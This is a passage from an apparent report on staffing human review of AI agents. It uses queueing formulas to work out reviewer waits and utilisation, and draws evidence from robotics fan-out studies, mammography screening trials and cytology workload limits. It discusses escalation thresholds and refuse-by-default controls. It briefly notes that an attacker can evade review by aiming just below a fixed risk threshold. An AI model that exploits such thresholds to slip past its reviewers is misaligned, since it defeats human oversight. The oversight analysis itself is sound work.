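If the invented company hires just enough reviewers to supply the 910 pure hours a month that its cases need, it will still fall behind, because cases don't arrive evenly and it can't save unused hours for later. A reviewer who spends 24 minutes on each case can read 20 in eight hours. If ten cases arrive on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, the average is 20 a day, but the reviewer runs out of work halfway through Monday and still has ten cases left on Tuesday evening. If exactly 20 arrive on every later day, the backlog stays at ten.

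The measure that matters here is utilisation, written ρ:

ρ = review work arriving ÷ review work the team can do in the same time

If incoming reviews need 100% or more of the available productive hours, the backlog never settles at a steady level. Below 100% it does settle, but the average wait can still be much longer than the time it takes to read an item.

### How long a case waits

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study teams that check AI work with a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. It gives the average wait before a reviewer starts on a case:

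W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

S is the mean time per case, and c is the standard deviation of those times divided by their mean. The three factors stand for congestion, variability and the length of a typical case.

The formula follows from what a new case has to wait for. With probability ρ the reviewer is already busy, and the case in progress then has S × (1 + c²)/2 left to run on average. The reviewer must also read the cases already in line. Their average number is the arrival rate times W, so reading them takes ρ × W. Adding the two gives

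W = ρ × S × (1 + c²)/2 + ρ × W

and solving for W gives the formula. It assumes that cases arrive independently of each other, at a steady average rate.

For one reviewer with 24-minute cases and c = 1, the variability factor is 1 and the waits are as follows.

| Utilisation | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 96 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 216 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 456 minutes |

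Going from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more work out of the reviewer and adds four hours to the average wait.

If every case took exactly 24 minutes, c would be zero and the waits would halve. Waits grow longer when case lengths vary more. In the demand estimate's example, a team's cases take ten minutes nine times out of ten and two and a half hours otherwise. The mean is still 24 minutes, but c is 1.75, and the wait at 80% utilisation is 195 minutes instead of 96. A new case is more likely to arrive during a long case than a short one, so the case in progress has nearly 49 minutes left on average, twice the mean length of a whole case. A planner who knows only the mean can therefore badly misjudge the wait, even with the right monthly hours.

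Arrivals may also come in bursts, for instance if all the agents start at nine o'clock or resume together after an outage. Kingman's approximation allows for this by replacing (1 + c²)/2 with (a² + c²)/2, where a measures the variability of the gaps between arrivals in the same way. Independent arrivals have a = 1. If a² were 3 and c were 1, every wait in the table would double.

### Several reviewers and a 30-minute deadline

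Bartolucci and Vivo treat a whole team as one fast reviewer. For separate people sharing a queue, the better formula is one used by Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for controlling what AI agents do while they run:

W = P × S ÷ (n × (1 − ρ))

Here n is the number of reviewers and P is the chance that all of them are busy when a new case arrives, calculated with the standard Erlang C formula. This version assumes c = 1 and gives the waits below for three reviewers and 24-minute cases. The last column shows how many cases would miss a 30-minute deadline under the same assumptions. Thirty minutes is OpenAI's target for a person to look at serious escalations.

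| Utilisation | Chance that all three are busy | Average wait | Cases waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 13 minutes | 16% |
| 80% | 65% | 26 minutes | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 65 minutes | 56% |

Waits are much shorter when reviewers share a queue. At 90% utilisation, cases would wait 216 minutes on average if three reviewers had separate queues, because one reviewer might be idle while another had a long line.

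The average wait is a poor test of whether cases meet a deadline. At 80% utilisation, the three reviewers meet the 30-minute target on average but miss it for nearly a third of cases. With a single reviewer at 50% utilisation, cases wait an average of 24 minutes, but 27% miss the target. For 95% of cases to meet it, three reviewers could be only about 54% utilised. Anyone setting a deadline should therefore specify what share of cases must meet it, and whether the clock stops when a reviewer opens the case or reaches a verdict, since the reading adds another 24 minutes.

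### Faster work and longer queues

Bartolucci and Vivo show that having AI do part of each task can lower the average time per task and still lengthen the wait. In their example, a person takes an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. With AI, the person checks a draft for half an hour but misses an error in 15% of drafts, which causes more work later. The average human time falls to 51 minutes, but the variation, c², rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

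For one person receiving a task every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes when they work by hand and 42 minutes with the AI route. The AI route has the shorter wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour. At those rates, someone working by hand is close to overload, so the time saved matters more than the added variability.

In this example, the longer wait has little effect on total time. Waiting and work together take about 93 minutes by either route, and the AI route is never more than about a minute slower at any arrival rate, so an agent that needs a finished verdict would hardly notice. The longer wait matters more when someone has to start looking within a fixed time, or when the rare repairs take longer than they do here.

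AI help can also let an overloaded team keep up with its work if it reduces total human time, including time spent on later repairs. The invented company's eight reviewers supply 805 hours against a demand of 910. If AI help saved 15% of the human time on every case it touched, it would have to cover at least 77% of the workload to stop the backlog from growing. Even if it covered every case, utilisation would be 96% and waits would still be long.

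Congestion also changes how much checking is worth doing. Every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the others in line, so a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should check only drafts whose risk of error exceeds

θ ÷ (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of the delay that an extra hour of checking causes, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ and with it the threshold. Drafts above the threshold get less time too.

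Bartolucci and Vivo work through a case in which risky drafts become more common. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, but the threshold for checking a draft rises from 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore pass drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of error without checking them, just when more drafts need checking. The model doesn't include tiredness, so more breaks wouldn't solve the problem.

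The 33% figure depends on missed errors doing little harm. In that example, a missed error counts as much as a four-hour delay to one task, which is far too little for a deleted database. The model also contains no data on how real reviewers behave, although it would help explain why busy engineers at the company He and colleagues studied gave so many approvals without comment. Bartolucci and Vivo add that an attacker can evade review by aiming just below a fixed threshold, so they suggest making some checks random.

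### When a verdict comes too late

Besanson gives each kind of escalation a reversibility window, the time within which an action can still be undone without growing costs. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the window, the escalation provides no real oversight. The organisation can then add reviewers, escalate earlier, forbid the action or accept that the system can't run with meaningful human oversight. Whatever it chooses, SARC requires the system to refuse any action that no reviewer can deal with in time.

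In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent wants to place an order for €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager approves, rejects or changes it, and refuses it if the manager doesn't answer in time. Allowing the order by default would remove the human check when managers were busiest.

Comparing the average wait with the window understates the risk of missed deadlines, because it leaves out the reading time and the cases that wait longer than average. Suppose one manager needs an average of three minutes per order and is busy half the time. Orders take an average of six minutes from arrival to decision, which is within the ten allowed, but about 19% would take longer than ten. The actual share of refusals would be somewhat lower, since each refusal removes an order from the queue.

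Refusing by default is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. For such work, the agent has to request approval before the first step.

The escalation rule also affects how many staff a team needs. Escalating more kinds of action raises the team's utilisation, and near 100% even a small increase makes the wait much longer. Besanson suggests telling agents the rules in advance so that they propose fewer actions that need a ruling. When reviewers are almost fully occupied, halving requests this way can help more than hiring.

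### Raising the bar as the queue grows

A different response to a crowded queue is to escalate less. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that gives every task a risk score between 0 and 1 and either lets the AI decide or sends the task to a person. The best policy in the model is to escalate when

expected cost of letting the AI decide ≥ cost of a human review + cost of the delay from one more case in the queue

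The last term grows with the backlog, so the threshold for escalation rises too. In their simulation, the expected cost of an AI decision is 50 times the square of the risk score, and a review costs 2. If an extra case caused no delays, the system would escalate every case scoring 0.2 or more. If it caused delays costing 6, the threshold would be 0.4.

The bar should usually fall when the AI becomes less reliable, for example because the incoming data have changed. If errors became twice as harmful in the same example, the bar would drop from 0.4 to about 0.28. Wang and Rachev show that the bar should fall only if the added risk outweighs the expected extra crowding, since an unreliable model will soon send more cases to the same people.

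They tested the policy on a simulated content-moderation service. A bar that moved with the backlog gave an average cost of 27.0. Making it also respond to the AI's reliability lowered the cost only slightly, to 26.1, but cut severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. A fixed bar cost 58.4, though this comparison is doubtful. The queue under the fixed bar averaged 0.22 cases, so people received almost nothing to review. If the published costs are per minute, as their size suggests, the model's own cost formulas give a cost of about 23 for a fixed bar of 0.3, which is less than the supposed optimum. The paper also puts the capacity of five reviewers at 7.5 tasks a minute, but its stated rate of 1.2 per reviewer gives 6. The case for a moving bar therefore rests more on the reasoning about costs than on the simulation.

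Wang and Rachev's rule and Besanson's rule lead to opposite actions when reviewers are busy, because one lets more AI decisions through and the other refuses them. Letting them through makes sense for decisions such as those on borderline social media posts, where a mistake is tolerable and delay also does harm. Refusal suits actions that nobody can undo, so a company with both kinds of case needs both rules.

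Neither rule makes up for a permanent lack of staff. Wang and Rachev prove that if the cases too risky to leave to the AI arrive faster than people can review them, every policy must either let the queue grow without end or break the safety limit. If all of the invented company's 910 hours were for such cases, eight reviewers could not keep up, wherever the bar was set. Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue.

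### How many agents one person can oversee

Some supervisors look after a set of running agents instead of taking cases from a shared queue. Robotics researchers have studied this arrangement for over two decades. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably while its user ignores it, and interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to spend on it. An AI agent that works alone for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention takes up a fifth of its supervisor's time, so the fan-out, the number of such agents one person can supervise, is five.

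With five such agents, the supervisor is 100% utilised. Unless the agents ask for help in perfect rotation, some of them wait. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on the number of agents per supervisor and a poor staffing target.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the equation with eight people who each had 18 simulated robots to steer through mazes. On average, they kept 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if the robots could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 if the robots could plan a route around them. The average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. The effort per robot was about the same for all three types, as the equation predicts, but Olsen and Wood calculated it from the fan-out instead of measuring it separately.

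In early attempts to measure neglect time, the researchers timed robots running alone. The equation then overestimated how many robots people could handle, because users didn't trust the robots and often stepped in before they got stuck. A company that times its agents without a supervisor present could make the same mistake. People also need time to decide which robot to help next and to recall what it was doing, and both probably take longer as the number of robots grows.

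Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula for people who supervise drones:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

WT is the time a drone waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help or is helping another drone. If each agent in the example above waited ten minutes per cycle, fan-out would fall from five to three.

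In the experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones with one of four levels of computer assistance. Waits averaged 264 seconds when operators failed to notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Including all the waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop came with the most automated system, which armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The largest came with a system that recommended schedule changes, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them. Only three people used each system, so the percentages are rough. A queueing formula assumes that reviewers notice each case when it arrives, so it would leave out most of the delay found in this experiment.

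The revised formula counts a machine's waiting time as operator time. That is sensible for a drone flying towards danger, but an AI agent that safely pauses until someone answers takes up none of its supervisor's time while it waits. A company that can tolerate idle agents may therefore assign more of them to each person. Researchers at Coventry University concluded that one person could efficiently supervise five self-driving vehicles without becoming overwhelmed.

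*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) applies a similar limit to programmers who supervise AI agents. The total time a developer spends monitoring agents must be less than the time left after communication with colleagues. If a developer had 70 such hours in a two-week period and each agent needed five hours of monitoring, the limit would be 13 agents, which would leave five hours for everything else. In Herbold's simulation, developers use the time left after monitoring first to review design proposals, then to handle escalations, and last to write code. Unanswered escalations slow the agents down and lead to more bugs and further escalations, so a team with too many agents can make its queue grow faster. Herbold assumed this feedback and did not measure it, but it gives another reason to stay well below the limit.

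### Staffing the running example with slack

According to the supply estimate, each of the invented company's reviewers provides about 101 pure hours a month.

| Reviewers | Pure hours a month | Utilisation with 910 hours of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 805 | 113% |
| 9 | 906 | just over 100% |
| 10 | 1,006 | 90% |
| 11 | 1,107 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,208 | 75% |

With eight reviewers, the backlog grows by 105 hours of work a month, or about 260 cases. Ten can keep up, but with almost no slack, and the company needs 12 to keep utilization below 80%.

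Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. That percentage isn't directly comparable with those in the table, which leave out breaks and delays. With breaks and delays included, 10 reviewers would be reading for about 77% of their time outside meetings, and 12 reviewers for about 64%.

The wait also depends on how many reviewers are reading at once. If all the cases arrived in office hours, 12 employees would provide about seven readers at a time. The average wait would be about five minutes, and 4% of cases would miss the 30-minute deadline. Ten employees would provide slightly fewer than six readers, and the average wait would be more than 20 minutes.

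When agents work through the night, keeping two people reading at every hour of a 730-hour month takes 1,460 pure hours, or 15 reviewers. If cases arrived evenly day and night, they would wait 15 minutes on average, and 19% would miss the deadline. Three readers at every hour would cut the average wait to two minutes and missed deadlines to under 2%, but would take 22 reviewers, who would spend only about 41% of their pure hours on cases. The company would pay for the remaining hours so that someone is available when a case arrives.

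Reviewers can use some of that slack for second readings and adjudications, which take 110 of the 910 hours. Many of these can wait for a quiet period. If ten reviewers always took new escalations first, their urgent workload would be 800 hours and their urgent utilisation just under 80%. A new case might still have to wait for someone to finish a second reading, unless reviewers were willing to interrupt their reading and lose their place.

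## Where reviewers' time differs from other labour

The staffing table gives every reviewer 101 pure hours a month and counts those hours as equal. Foresters can do much the same with a harvester because an hour among similar trees yields a similar volume of timber. The output of an hour of review is less predictable, and in some respects nobody can determine it even afterwards.

### Missed errors go uncounted

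An hour of tree felling produces a pile of logs that someone can measure, but an hour of review produces only a list of verdicts, which doesn't show which of the approved cases were bad. A company can easily count cases read per hour, but it is paying for bad cases caught, and it can't know that number without also knowing how many the reviewers missed.

Breast screening programmes can count their misses because an overlooked cancer usually turns up later in the medical records. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services and followed the women for 39 months. By that count, the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 43.7% of the cancers. Some cancers that appear three years later were probably invisible at the time of screening, so the detection rate depends partly on the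 length of the follow-up.

Companies can observe the output of review, but only slowly, and only if somebody tracks what happens to approved cases. Few have a record of their AI systems' mistakes comparable to a cancer registry. An engineer who fixes a bug a year after the code was reviewed may never find out who approved it.

### Specialists and generalists

Eight hours from a general reviewer may not replace one hour from someone who understands encryption. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* illustrates how uneven reviewers can be. Eight radiologists read mammograms in pairs, and the second reader caught 37 cancers that the first had missed. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37. If all eight radiologists had been equally skilled and had read the same number of images, two of them would have found about nine.

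Labour planners already budget each trade separately, because a shipyard can't cover a shortage of electricians with spare hours from its welders. Bartolucci and Vivo take a similar approach to review. Because the limit is often a few senior reviewers or specialists, they define a team's capacity as that group's attention instead of the team's total hours.

Suppose 200 of the invented company's 2,000 escalated cases need a security specialist. These cases take 80 hours a month, and the only specialist supplies 101 hours, so the specialist is busy for 79% of that time. By the queueing formula, a security case that arrives while the specialist is at work waits more than an hour and a half on average, even if the other reviewers are idle. With two specialists working at the same time, the average wait would be about five minutes. Separate budgets solve most of the problem, provided the company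 can tell which cases need a specialist before a generalist approves them.

### A ceiling on what more time can find

More time spent on a case usually finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. Bartolucci and Vivo describe this with the curve

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p(r) is the chance that a piece of AI work still contains an undetected error after r hours of review. Without any review the chance is p0. However long the review lasts, it never falls below p∞. The reviewer's skill, κ, sets how quickly the chance falls from one to the other.

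In the fatigue example, 100 of the invented company's 2,000 escalated cases were bad and fresh reviewers caught 80 of them in 24 minutes a case. Here p0 is 5%. If ten of the bad cases are impossible to recognise from the record, p∞ is 0.5%, and a κ of about 5.5 per hour gives the right result at 24 minutes (0.4 hours):

p(0.4) = 0.5% + 4.5% × e^(−2.2) ≈ 1%

That is 20 undetected bad cases out of 2,000. Other reading times give the following.

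| Minutes per case | Hours for 2,000 cases | Bad cases caught | Gain from the last 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| 24 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| 36 | 1,200 | 87 | 7 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 89 | 2 |

Doubling the reading time per case from 24 minutes to 48 takes 800 more hours and catches nine more bad cases. If the company had another 2,000 unread cases of the same kind, it could spend those 800 hours on them and catch 80 bad ones. Review hours are therefore much like logging hours when spent on new cases, but very different when spent on cases someone has already read.

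The shape of the curve rests on the assumption that the first minute of reading is the most productive. That may hold for finding a misplaced file, but not for finding a flaw that a reviewer can see only after half an hour of learning how the system works. For flaws like that, the curve would start flat, and cutting the time from 24 minutes to 12 could lose nearly all of the review's value.

The ceiling can also move if reviewers change their method. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the run failed. The other 28% had no such evidence in the log, so a reviewer would probably gain little by rereading it and more by checking a website or database the agents had used.

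### Two readers with the same blind spots

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad cases, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both will miss only 4%. This is correct only if one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's. In general, for two readers with the same miss rate m,

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and one if both readers always miss the same cases.

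Take the 100 bad cases again, and suppose neither reviewer can recognise ten of them. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining 90, independently of the other. Each then misses 10 + 10 = 20 cases, but together they miss

10 + 90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 11

instead of four. The correlation is about 0.44. The second reader has caught nine more cases for 800 more hours, exactly what the company would have gained by giving the first reader 48 minutes per case.

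Fewer cases get past both reviewers if their blind spots differ. If each is blind to a different ten cases and misses one in nine of the rest, as before, only about three cases will get past both. A manager may therefore gain more by pairing reviewers with different backgrounds than by simply adding a second reading.

In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist caught 63.9% of cancers on average and a pair caught 68.6%. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have caught about 87%. The figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the two radiologists' misses, much higher than in the example. Some of that correlation must come from cancers that nobody could have seen. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which only 20–30% of cancers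 diagnosed between screenings had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so a second reader can't do much to catch the rest.

Reviewers can also influence each other. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* looked at 83,265 Scottish examinations in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers were more likely to agree with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Hiding the first opinion would remove that influence, but readers with the same training might still miss the same things.

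A company can't measure shared blind spots just by comparing its reviewers. In *Screening mammography*, the first reader found cancer in 0.68% of 54,808 women, the second in 0.63%, and the final joint decision in 0.78%. If the joint decision kept every cancer that either reader found, both readers had found 0.53%. The second reader therefore caught 78% of the first reader's cancers, and the first caught 84% of the second's. If the readers' misses were independent, both would miss only about 3.5% of all cancers. Yet the pairs in the study of eight radiologists missed 31%, once the count included cancers that came to light later. The programmes differ, but an estimate based on comparing readers would be too low in any programme where both readers overlooked the same cancers.

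### What AI help does to an hour

Lång and colleagues reported the first results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the others. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, and radiologists looked at these marks after their own first reading.

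At the interim stage, with 80,000 women enrolled, radiologists had made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the ordinary screening group, or 44% fewer with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same percentage reduction for the whole trial, with 338 cancers found in the AI group and 262 in the other group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also counts the cancers diagnosed between screenings. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

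Radiologists found 5.5 cancers per thousand readings with AI support and 2.4 without it. The same 16 people did both kinds of reading and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap. Even a careful measurement of detections per hour, made before the software arrived, would have been wrong by more than a factor of two afterwards.

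Foresters don't expect a time study of chainsaws to predict the output of a harvester, so they usually time the work again with the new machine. Review teams can do the same when their AI tools change, but those tools change often, and the teams need to measure detection again as well as speed.

The trial counted readings and did not measure the time saved. Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 readings an hour, the interim reduction would save one radiologist 4.6 months. The 36,886 readings saved would take about 738 hours, which implies 160 hours of reading a month, a full-time schedule with no leave, meetings or breaks. At the invented company's 101 pure hours per person a month, the saving would be more than seven months.

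Hours may also fall by less than the number of readings if the software removes the easy cases and leaves people with the hard ones. In MASAI, the highest-risk mammograms made up about 13% of individual readings with AI support, compared with 7% under double reading. Even if each of these took three times as long to read as any other mammogram, reading time would still have fallen by about 41%, compared with a 46% fall in the number of individual readings. The share of cases that went to a joint meeting of two radiologists was almost the same, at 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without.

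The effect would be larger if AI cleared easy cases without any human reading. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German system that labelled 56.7% of mammograms as normal. Radiologists still read these, for an average of 39 seconds each, compared with 67 seconds for the others. Removing the mammograms labelled normal would save about 43% of the reading time and raise the average time per mammogram by 31%. Some of the gap may exist because radiologists read faster when they saw the "normal" label.

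If the invented company's monitor cleared the same share of its 2,000 cases, and reading times followed the same pattern, reviewers would have 866 cases left. A planner who still allowed 24 minutes per case would budget 346 hours, but the reviewers would need about 31 minutes per case, or 454 hours in total.

AI can also make a human reading less useful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI and human first readers caught almost the same share of cancers, 83.6% and 84.3%. After a radiologist gave a second opinion, the share rose to 90.7% when the first reader was human but only to 85.2% when it was AI. The plausible range for the AI's own rate was 76% to 91%, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is a reason to measure each arrangement of people and software separately rather than assume that MASAI's gains will appear wherever a review team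 adds AI.

### Careful work on the wrong checks

Reviewers can also spend plenty of time on a case without testing the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but still passed the task's built-in tests. The participants knew those tests covered only basic functions.

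They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five. Their confidence was about as high when they succeeded, so a manager couldn't have used it to decide which work needed a second reader.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of those they only repeated a supplied example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't come to zero.

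Participants' tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks. In five of those, participants failed to recognise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the problem but didn't fix it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Someone who finds a defect then needs time to repair it, so the difference isn't good evidence that five more minutes would have helped. Going by these averages, about 4.2 of the 9.2 hours spent on these tasks went into work that still had the defect at the end, though those hours would look as productive as the others on a timesheet.

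Skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. If their misses were independent, five beginners would be needed to outperform one advanced programmer, and more if beginners tend to overlook the same defects. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the five-to-one ratio is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

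People can learn to choose better checks. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants made extra checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second, more of those checks addressed the task's requirements. Practice may explain some of the gain, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with the share of participants who fixed them ranging from 8% to 75%. Still, a few hours of feedback could help a review team more than the same hours of extra reading.

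Reviewers of long agent logs also have to decide where to look. In the failed runs studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the mistake typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a further two thirds of the run later. A reviewer who starts at the end and has time for only half the log will often not reach the mistake.

### Rest, interruptions and knowing the agent

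Industrial engineers' fatigue allowances grew out of physical work like the shipyard electrician's, where rest restores a worker's ability to lift. Mental work doesn't follow this pattern as closely. During long sessions, English mammogram readers sped up and flagged fewer mammograms, although anyone applying a fatigue allowance would have expected them to slow down. A review team can calculate allowances the same way but needs its own evidence for the percentages.

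Forestry's 15-minute limit is a convention for sorting delays and doesn't mark a change in a person's attention. For a reviewer, the number of interruptions may matter more than their length. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to find their place after each interruption. One 12-minute interruption then takes up 14 minutes, while four 3-minute interruptions take up 20. PSH15 would count 12 minutes of short delay in both cases, but a team that has kept its original log can choose a different cut-off or count interruptions separately.

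When work resumes, the reviewer also has to know what the agent is doing, which is a harder problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people can oversee an agent only if they have a working mental model of it, which means knowing what it is trying to do, what it has already done, which tools it is using and what it plans next. Agents produce this information faster than people can absorb it, and current software presents it poorly. When most requests are routine, people fall back on quick judgements and find it difficult to switch to careful analysis when an unusual one arrives.

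Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem gets worse with time, because people who leave a task to an agent get less practice at it and know less about its context. They are therefore least prepared to step in when the agent fails. If developers then train the next agent on those people's approvals, the training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder.

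More staff won't solve this, since a new reviewer starts without the mental model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend shifts and breaks for long tasks, but each reviewer who takes over needs time to understand what the agent is doing. If that takes 30 minutes, one person following an eight-hour run spends half an hour on it, while four people on two-hour shifts spend two hours in total, unless good handover notes shorten the process.

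One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a document to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise during a long plan. That difference is real, but there is still little evidence of lasting damage to reviewers' abilities. Much of the evidence, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, comes from people using AI for their own work rather than from full-time reviewers. There is little sign that reading mammograms reduces the skill of those who do it.

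Those readers, however, practise their whole task every day, whereas someone who only approves an agent's code may stop writing code. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. If the invented company's reviewers spent half a day a week on this, a budget that counted only reading time would treat about a tenth of their time as wasted. Supply would fall from 805 pure hours a month to roughly 725, and the shortfall against the 910 hours needed would grow from 105 hours to about 185.

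### What carries over from forestry

Nearly all of these differences arise while a reviewer is reading. The rest of the shift is much more like a forestry worker's shift. If a reviewer waits ten minutes for a test to run, the company loses ten minutes of that person's time, regardless of their skill or what they would have found. An observer can time the wait without knowing whether any verdict was right. The same is true of time spent learning a new rulebook, repairing a broken tool or sitting with an empty queue.

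Forestry's methods for handling preparation, waiting and interference therefore also work well for human review. Once the invented company has measured its own delays, it can calculate how many scheduled hours it needs for 910 hours of reading. It has no comparable way to calculate how many bad cases reviewers will catch in those hours. A forester can multiply machine hours by cubic metres per hour to estimate output, but a reviewer's detections per hour vary with the person, the software, the time already spent on the case and the choice of what to check.

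## Setting limits, checking the review and closing a shortfall

Laboratories that screen cervical smears have as much trouble counting what their reviewers miss as AI developers do. US law limits how many slides one person may read in a day, and the long history of that limit shows what questions anyone setting a cap on human review of AI would have to answer.

### A legal cap on slides

Congress tightened laboratory regulation in 1988, after The Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills" that rushed their staff. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, describes screeners of that period who were paid per case or had to read more than 200 slides a day.

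Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours across all laboratories. Reading all 100 must take at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes a slide. The limit is proportionally lower for anyone who screens for less time, so a person working four hours may read 50 slides. The inspector Robert Bredt told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by reading it in four minutes.

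The rule forbids laboratories to treat the maximum of 100 as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor judges performance partly from a second reading of at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative. When a patient is found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-read that patient's negative slides from the past five years. A company could do something similar by tracing each AI incident back to the person who approved the action.

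Laboratories have been less strict in practice than the law is on paper. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum, and he had never seen a laboratory notice on its own that someone was reading too many slides. Laboratories checked the daily slide count but not the hours, so the breaches he found with a calculator surprised them.

The number has little science behind it. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes it to expert consensus. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the United Kingdom. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a limit of 80 cervical slides in revisions to the state's standards.

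Even the eight hours are open to interpretation. Gill (2012) complained to a federal advisory committee that laboratories define screening time differently, so that "an hour is not an hour". A person on an eight-hour shift might spend seven hours screening. If the whole shift counts, that person may read 100 slides, at an average of 4.2 minutes each. If only screening hours count, the limit falls to 87 slides.

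### Half slides and hurried screeners

Since 2003, laboratories have been able to use imaging systems that pick out the parts of a slide most likely to show disease. With the ThinPrep system, a screener looks at 22 selected fields and may report the slide as negative if they all look normal. If anything looks suspicious, the screener reads the whole slide manually.

The FDA at first allowed up to 200 slides a day with this system. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) point out in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* that nobody in the trial behind that limit read as many slides in a day as the highest figures it reported. One screener averaged 4.5 hours of screening a day, and the figure of 230 slides came from assuming the same pace for eight hours. The screener must have read about 129 a day. A planner who multiplies a reviewer's cases per productive hour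 by the length of the shift makes the same mistake.

In 2010 the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* clarified the counting. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, as one if the screener does only a full manual reading, and as one and a half if the selected fields lead to a full reading. If a share f of machine-assisted slides needs both, the average slide counts as

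0.5 × (1 − f) + 1.5 × f = 0.5 + f

so by this rule the machine saves labour only if fewer than half of the slides need a full reading.

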